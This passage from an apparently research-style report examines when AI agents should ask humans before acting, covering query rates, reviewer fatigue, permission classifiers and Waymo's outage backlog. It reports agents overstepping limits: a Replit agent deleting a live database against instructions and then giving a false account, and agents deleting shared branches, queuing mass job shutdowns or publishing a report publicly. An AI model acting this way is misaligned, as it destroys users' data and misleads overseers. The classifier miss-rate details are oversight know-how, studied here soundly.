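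He tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which left out important information. He scored the agents with a measure similar to Ask-F1, based on whether they asked when a task required it and didn't ask otherwise. On the household tasks, the average score was 73% higher than with a prompt that asks for a single confidence figure. This improvement required only a different prompt, but the score doesn't measure whether the agents completed more tasks.

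### A game where the agent misses the point

Every method so far relies on the agent, or a model working for it, to detect its own uncertainty. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that had learned the wrong goal and didn't detect the error. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often jumped over it and carried on to the wall. In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't want.

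The researchers then let the agent ask a mentor, which was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in varied places. They tried five ways of detecting uncertainty from the agent's choice of action, such as asking whenever its preferred action had a low probability. All five improved its results over 1,000 levels. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and mostly asked after it had already made its mistake and reached the wall to find no coin there.

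Asking at random, the comparison Plaut mentioned, clearly beat the five methods based on the agent's actions and did about as well as the better of two detectors for unusual scenes. Random questions probably helped because many came early in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. One was given the screen, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other was given only the agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and seemed to ask near ledges instead. The agent's representation probably left out the coin because the agent had never needed it to score well. If so, no test of the agent's own uncertainty could detect the coin.

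Both systems did much better than the agent did with any other way of asking, and even better than the mentor playing alone. So an agent that chooses its questions well can stay capable while asking rarely. However, these systems had practised on the same levels they were tested on, which a developer can't arrange when preparing an agent for unfamiliar situations.

More varied training is another solution. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent whose training levels placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth learned to find it wherever it was, so it had no need to ask. This works only if the developer thinks to vary the right thing, and asking is most useful for variations nobody thought of.

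Language models have already learned why people keep backups, so they are less likely to miss the equivalent of the coin in CoinRun. When the agents in AgentAbstain failed, the problem was usually visible to them. This looks different from the failure in CoinRun, and a better detector of unfamiliar situations might not help these agents much.

### Robots that ask when several plans remain

An older robot experiment shows how to choose a query rate to meet a target. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one the person means.

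The language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. These scores may be very inaccurate, so the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the correct step in each. They used these to find a cut-off that the correct step's score would reach in, say, 85% of situations. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step whose score reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the two bowls score 0.5 and 0.4, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, it goes ahead with the first.

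This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees that at least 85% of the time the steps the robot keeps include the correct one, however unreliable the model's confidence is. The guarantee holds only if new situations are like the 400 examples. The task guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly and the robot to carry out the step.

| Robot's task | Success without help | Success with help | How often it needed help |
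|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Moving and disposing of objects in a kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

The robots achieved their higher success rate by asking many questions. In the sorting task, they needed help at least once in 92% of trials. Better models might need less help. When Ren and colleagues tested the kitchen plans with GPT-3.5, which had an odd bias towards certain answer letters, it needed help 86% of the time to plan as well as Google's PaLM 2 did with help 67% of the time. Both models are long out of date.

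The method is less suited to preventing rare disasters. With $N$ examples, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee without asking every time is $1/(N+1)$, or about one in 400 here. To guarantee one in 10,000, it would need 9,999 examples. The researchers labelled 400 single-step examples in an hour and a half, so labelling 9,999 at that speed would take them about 37 hours. To guarantee one in a million, they would need about 3,750 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. The examples would also have to include the kinds of situation that lead to disaster.

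### What simulated users leave out

Almost all the answers in these experiments came from a program or researchers who already knew the right answer. The answers arrived immediately, and the researchers designed them to be correct. In HiL-Bench, every gap has one exact solution, which the simulated colleague knows. Real users may not know the answer, or may not decide what they want until the agent asks.

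Even occasional wrong answers would matter when a task depends on several of them. If an administrator is wrong one time in ten and any error ruins the task, she would get all four of four questions right only 66% of the time. An agent that asked about every gap and would otherwise pass 91% of the database tasks would therefore pass about 60%.

Deng and colleagues also leave out the time spent waiting for an answer. They count a question as one step, so by that measure their trained questioner lengthens a task by about 1%, close to the limit Christiano thought developers could tolerate. If a person took five minutes over each answer, its average of 1.2 questions would add six minutes to every task. That would hardly matter on a job that takes a day, but it would make a two-minute job four times as long. The reward used to train Qwen3 32B does not penalize relevant questions, so it does not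 teach the model to account for the time that even a good question takes from the user.

The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench rejects broad questions as irrelevant, whereas a real colleague who was asked "Is there anything I should know about these backups?" might mention that no other copy exists. Some of the questions that HiL-Bench counts as wasted would probably have gotten useful answers from a person, so the benchmark may underestimate how much capability agents could keep by asking.

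Unlike the simulated users, a real administrator has other work to do, and several agents may be waiting for her at once. She may therefore answer late or approve a deletion without looking inside the folder.

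## Studies of the people who are asked

Suppose an agent has ten hours of work to do and stops twenty times to ask its administrator a question. If each answer takes fifteen minutes, the job takes fifteen hours, and the agent spends a third of that time waiting. If the agent becomes ten times faster, its own work takes one hour but the waiting still takes five, so the whole job takes six hours and is only 2.5 times faster. Waiting now accounts for five-sixths of the total. To bring that back down to a third, the agent would have to ask two questions instead of twenty.

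### Waiting for an answer

The calculation assumes that the agent does nothing while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can keep working. Several agents send their questions to the same person, and each agent's task lacks one piece of information. In each period an agent can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question, carry on while the question is pending, and withdraw it if a search succeeds. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each delay, search, interruption and answer carries a penalty, and the agents should keep the total low.

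Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask early when it has other work to do. In one of their examples, a single search has a 50% chance of finding the missing detail, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person answers 50% of the time. An agent with one piece of other work left should ask immediately, because the person can answer while it works, but searching would delay that work. If the person is busy, the agent searches, and asks again if the search fails. Under this optimal policy, the person answers 75% of the time.

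The order in which the person should answer questions depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose purchase A is urgent and its missing detail is probably in the records, while purchase B is less urgent and its detail probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first. If they are joined by purchase C, the least urgent of the three but one that only she can settle, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free to deal with C. No method that scores each agent's question separately can get both cases right, because A and B are the same in both.

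Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. They tested it on 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. A policy that plans well for each agent but ignores the others had a cost only about 1% higher than the method's in these small cases. With 48 tasks, coordination reduced the cost by 12% compared with that policy.

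They also ran a small trial in which language model agents chose suppliers and a script answered for the person. The method had the lowest average cost, or tied for it, in all four settings, but each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely. In the study's model, answers are always correct and the agents know the odds that a search will succeed. No agent can go ahead on a guess, so the study shows how to lower the cost of a cautious policy but can't compare it with an aggressive one.

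Better coordination also doesn't give the person more time. Suppose the administrator spends five of the fifteen minutes in the opening example working on the answer. Each job then takes 100 minutes of her day, so she can serve fewer than five jobs in eight hours, no matter how fast the agents are or how many run at once. To handle more jobs with the same number of questions per job, she has to spend less time on each answer.

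### How carefully people check

People who work with automated systems often accept the systems' advice without checking it, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of work in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

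The bias persists with newer AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Experiments like this may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine that did used paid online workers. Those workers had no stake in the result, so they had less reason to check the AI's output than an administrator who would have to explain a lost database.

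Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to an agent asking for permission. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were within the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, for example by permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

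| How the agent asked | People | Average number of prompts | Share of overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% |
| About actions that an AI model flagged | 44 | 10.0 | 46% |
| According to rules the user had set | 35 | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. They allowed 94% of the actions the task required, so they were not rejecting actions at random. But about a third of the people approved the permanent deletion. In the backup example, a reviewer who errs this often isn't worth asking about a deletion with a 1% chance of losing 5,000 points, so the agent should leave the folder alone.

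Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here, although a list of 18 is probably too short to tire anyone. People who set their own rules approved the most overreach. They could have told the agent never to delete anything, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. The cause isn't clear because Yan compared whole designs, and some later participants went straight into the rule-setting group without random assignment. All three groups reported similarly high control over the agent, so people's sense of control was a poor guide to how much they blocked. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. For example, a traveller might want insurance she hadn't asked for.

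Reviewing finished work is harder, because it can contain errors and still look right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

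Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, but the difference suggests that careful checking would make the agent wait considerably longer. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that differences in difficulty between tasks didn't explain the gap. Success also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Practice may account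 for part of this rise, but regular feedback on missed errors seems worth trying.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers for longer, analysing 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

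Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so the fifteen minutes in the opening example seem too short.

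Interviews support the habit explanation. Software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when they were short of time. One refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

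Badly designed prompts can make a careful answer nearly impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command rather than what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A prompt reading "this will delete 800 gigabytes, and no other copy exists" would be much easier for the administrator to judge, provided the agent has checked that this is true.

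*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more often can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention falls as requests increase. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions she is asked about when an agent asks five times a day, but only 30% when it asks about all 300 of its actions. Asking five times is safer if those questions include more than a third of the dangerous actions. No study here measures both catch rates in the same people, so the best query rate is unknown.

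### Who knows more

Even a careful reviewer can make a decision worse if the agent understands it better than she does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Differences were measured in Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but they did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

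According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the same analysis found that teams gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, a review step that helps a weak system will start to do harm as the system improves. The evidence is less settled than these figures suggest, because the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

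The same researchers have since repeated the exercise with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draw on 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of the two partners working alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average team would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results. Only 171 of the effects compare teams with the better partner, and results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of that work.

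Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, though the division may not be the cause. The finding is relevant to claim B because an agent that asks only about selected decisions is dividing the work. The averages therefore apply best to an agent that has every decision reviewed.

Medicine shows how large the gap in knowledge can be. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains that the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must request each further finding from another model. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of cases. Doctors did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

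The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the AI was compared with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a study that included actual emergency patients in Boston.

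These studies compare doctors with AI but don't test doctors who review the AI's diagnoses. A rough calculation suggests that such a review might add little. Suppose a doctor spots all of the 17% of cases that MAI-DxO gets wrong and substitutes her own diagnosis, which is right 36% of the time. Accuracy would rise by about 6 points, but that gain would disappear if she also overturned more than about 7% of the correct diagnoses. In practice the gain would be smaller, because she would miss some of the errors and the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder for her too.

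A diagnosis is a question of fact, whereas whether a patient would accept a risky operation to gain an extra year of life depends on what she wants. The backup folder raises both kinds of question. A capable agent can often establish whether a second copy exists by comparing files, which is more reliable than an administrator's memory. The company decides whether it wants to keep last year's records. The agent may be able to predict that decision from past ones, but the administrator can overrule the prediction, and it makes little sense to call her wrong because an AI expected something else.

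As agents learn more facts, they should therefore ask fewer factual questions and keep asking about wishes they can't infer. Facts and wishes are hard to separate fully, because what people want depends on what they believe. An administrator who thinks a second copy exists will approve the deletion, so the agent needs to tell her what it has found. People's stated wishes also aren't perfectly stable. In Yan's experiment, even when people decided on every action themselves, their decisions matched the preferences they had given beforehand only about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatch may reflect details that people saw only when the request arrived.

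The team experiments may also understate how much a reviewer helps when the stakes are high, because they measure ordinary performance rather than rare disasters.

### Help from other AI systems

Christiano's answer to the knowledge problem is that users can get help from other AI systems. A simple example is a model that screens requests before they reach the person. In Yan's experiment, the screening model flagged ten of the agent's 18 actions, including all seven that went too far. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed. The system instead asked people about the flagged actions, and much of the screening's benefit was lost because they approved 46% of the overreaching ones. The experiment included only seven overreaching actions, all scripted, which is too few to show that such screening works in general.

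Help can also make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants who saw a long display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Such an interface would shorten the wait in the opening example, but the extra confidence is a drawback if it makes people stop checking sooner.

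Other methods try to supply the knowledge that the person lacks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In a *debate*, AI systems argue for different answers and a judge tries to decide which is correct. The paper reports that this helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A capable agent often knows things its user doesn't.

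More recent results are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that people do revise wrong judgements after an AI debate, and that those who were initially less confident benefit more. Debate may therefore help less for people like those in the programming study, who were usually confident when they missed a defect. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AI advisers work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. For the backup folder, such a point might be whether the files in the two folders are identical, which an administrator can verify without following the rest of the argument.

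It is uncertain how long these methods will keep working. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models became better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Better assistants may therefore keep a person useful for longer, but not indefinitely.

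An assistant can also steer the person it helps. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers' scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial was tiny, and agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign, but people who rely on the same assistant may all miss the same problem. The AI checked its own critique, rated it 8 and found no faults. One human reviewer went back to the paper and warned that the critique could be biased.

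Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. An administrator could look at the folder and form her own view before she reads the assistant's advice. But that takes some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and it helps only if she knows enough to form a useful view.

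## Observation of deployed agents

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had a very cautious default setting. It asked the user to approve every command and every change to a file (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Users could answer each prompt, tell the agent to stop asking about certain commands, or switch the prompts off. Unlike the people in most experiments, these users were working on their own projects and had something to lose if the agent damaged their work.

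### How users respond to prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports what users did with these options.

| Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|
| Approved a request to take an action | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started with all prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had ever bypassed prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |

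An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. The rejected plans show that users do object when the agent explains in advance what it will do. A plan is probably also easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a job.

To find out how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the fatigue seen in other studies. The testers worked in a practice environment where nothing could go wrong, so developers working with their own databases would probably reject more dangerous commands.

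They would have to catch far more harmful actions for asking to be worthwhile when the stakes are high. In the earlier example, a deletion gains 10 points but has a 1% chance of losing 5,000. If the administrator approves 86% of harmful deletions and every harmless one, asking her is worth about −33 points, compared with −40 for deleting the folder without asking and 0 for leaving it alone.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users.

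Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action. These users may also give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who reported giving their agents more autonomy also reported approving things without close review more often.

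Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that do damage slowly or that the user can undo. It is little use against the deletion in the server example, which takes ninety seconds. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

### How often the agent asks

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and on the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. The study took 500,000 of its completed turns and had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

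- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague request (13%);
- to request missing passwords or access (12%);
- to get approval before taking an action (11%).

Most of these questions help the agent do the job well, and only the last group is directly about whether the agent should take an action. This gives some support to claim B, because an agent that many people choose to use asks fairly often and asks more when the work is harder. But the study didn't measure whether the questions came at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent stops.

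Human involvement, by contrast, appears to fall as tasks become more complex. The study also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none.

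Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. An agent that could recognise these actions and asked the user only about them would ask about fewer than one in a hundred of its actions.

The study's one piece of evidence about claim A is that the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If more capable models were the main cause, turn length should have jumped with each model release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that users gradually trusted the agent with more ambitious work and that the product improved. The trend partly reversed after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Longer turns aren't necessarily more aggressive, because a careful agent may work for an hour without doing anything dangerous.

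From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This could be because the agent had learned more of the answers, or because staff had become better at giving instructions.

### Bigger jobs and more agents per person

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. It measured how much work people delegate rather than how often they approve it. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the growth is more informative than the exact levels.

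The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users therefore tend to hand over the largest task at the start. Gulati and colleagues found that this is also when information about the goal is most valuable.

In one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at some point. The 1% of employees who used agents most had them working for about 71 hours a day in total, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

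This creates the queue that Wang and colleagues modelled. In their example, two Codex agents stop at the same time, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer can combine two discounts. Neither question is difficult, but the same person has to answer both.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

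If waiting takes 80% of a session, removing all the waits would make it five times as fast. A bolder agent that asked less often would avoid only some of them, because it would still have to wait after finishing until someone read the result and gave it another task. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent idle does little harm if its result isn't urgent.

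### Automatic permission decisions

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with *auto mode* for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Large business customers still had to opt in. Auto mode uses a second model, called a classifier, to decide whether the agent may take an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The agent can read and search files without permission, and it can take actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
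2. It can edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about any action it has flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and hand control to a person.

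The classifier's written rules are among the clearest public statements of what a developer thinks an agent should not do on its own. The more than twenty default rules fall into four groups. They bar the agent from destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, relying on code or services it has no reason to trust, and bypassing reviews or interfering with other people's work. Users can add rules and exceptions, but auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

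The consent rules are also strict. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something the way an assistant might persuade a person. But the classifier may also lack useful information. If the agent cancels a job, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

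Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets through more than twice as many excessive actions. Whether it helps overall depends on the stakes. With a 1% chance of losing 50 points, the full process is worth about 9.8 points per deletion and the quick decision alone about 9.0. If the possible loss is 5,000 points at the same odds, the full process is worth about 1.4 and the quick decision about 5.8. Ideally, an agent should use a stricter check when more could go wrong. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to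 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The facts of the action were easier to judge than the user's wishes. This supports the idea that agents should keep asking users what they want even when they no longer need help with facts.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. But Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

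Auto mode is cautious even though it doesn't often ask a person, so a low query rate doesn't show that an agent is unsupervised. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Developers also try to influence when the agent itself stops. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, which covers cases where an action is harmless but isn't what the user meant.

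Anthropic also reports that, at business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than other users. If approval prompts caused the entire difference, they reduced output by a fifth, far more than the 1% overhead that Christiano thought developers could tolerate. But keener or more experienced programmers may have adopted auto mode first, so its real effect could be much smaller.

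### When agents exceeded their instructions

The best-known public incident happened in 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and then gave a false account of what it had done. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but nothing enforced that instruction. The agent still had the access it needed to delete the data, and it did so without asking. Asking would almost certainly have prevented the loss, since Lemkin had already given the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a news report of the case under the heading "Catastrophic failure", but Lemkin was later able to restore the data, so it wasn't a catastrophe by this report's definition.

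Anthropic has published examples adapted from its internal log of incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them without asking which ones the user meant. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic doesn't say which permission setting was in use, but asking the user which branches to delete would probably have prevented the mistake. A permission prompt showing only the command might not have, because people approve those so readily.

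Anthropic's account of the new default describes two other cases at the company in which auto mode was on. During a long session, an agent tried to stop programs in about two thousand containers on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The agent didn't ask first, and the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Asking might have worked if the agent had described the consequences, but a routine prompt late in a long session is the kind that the testers approved about 95% of the time.

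In the other case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. This question prevented harm, but it came from the permission system rather than the agent.

None of these agents stopped because it was unsure, so Dewey's first three conditions for checking in, which depend on the agent noticing its own ignorance, would have done little to stop them. His fourth condition, that the action could cause significant harm, is close to what the classifier checks. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeager agents trying to help. When it introduced the classifier, it said it didn't see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The incidents look like aggressive policies in the sense used here, but they don't show whether compute caused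 them.

### When asking failed in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars also sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice but doesn't take control of the car.

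Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation and created a backlog. The delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The mayor said that Waymo cars had blocked some emergency vehicles, and he asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

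The company hasn't published the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but an example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, but receive 60 during a power cut. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits half an hour for an answer. This risk wouldn't be visible in the average query rate over a year, because the extra requests all arrive on the day when every car meets the same problem.

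Stopping also caused harm. An agent that does nothing scores 0 in the off-switch calculations, but a car stopped in a junction does damage while it waits. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. To clear the road, someone might have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in their model.

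Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says it is now adapting them to its current scale. It is also giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can "navigate more decisively". If the information is good, the cars will ask less often without becoming more reckless. Another option is to change the threshold for asking when staff are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can do this with its customer-service agents. This is reasonable for table reservations, but in an emergency, staff are busiest just when the situation is least familiar. A car that asked less at those times would need some other safe way to act, such as pulling over.

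### Chosen settings and missing denominators

This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because users choose their own settings. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may not mean that auto mode is safer, because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. If they follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more of the jobs where serious harm is possible.

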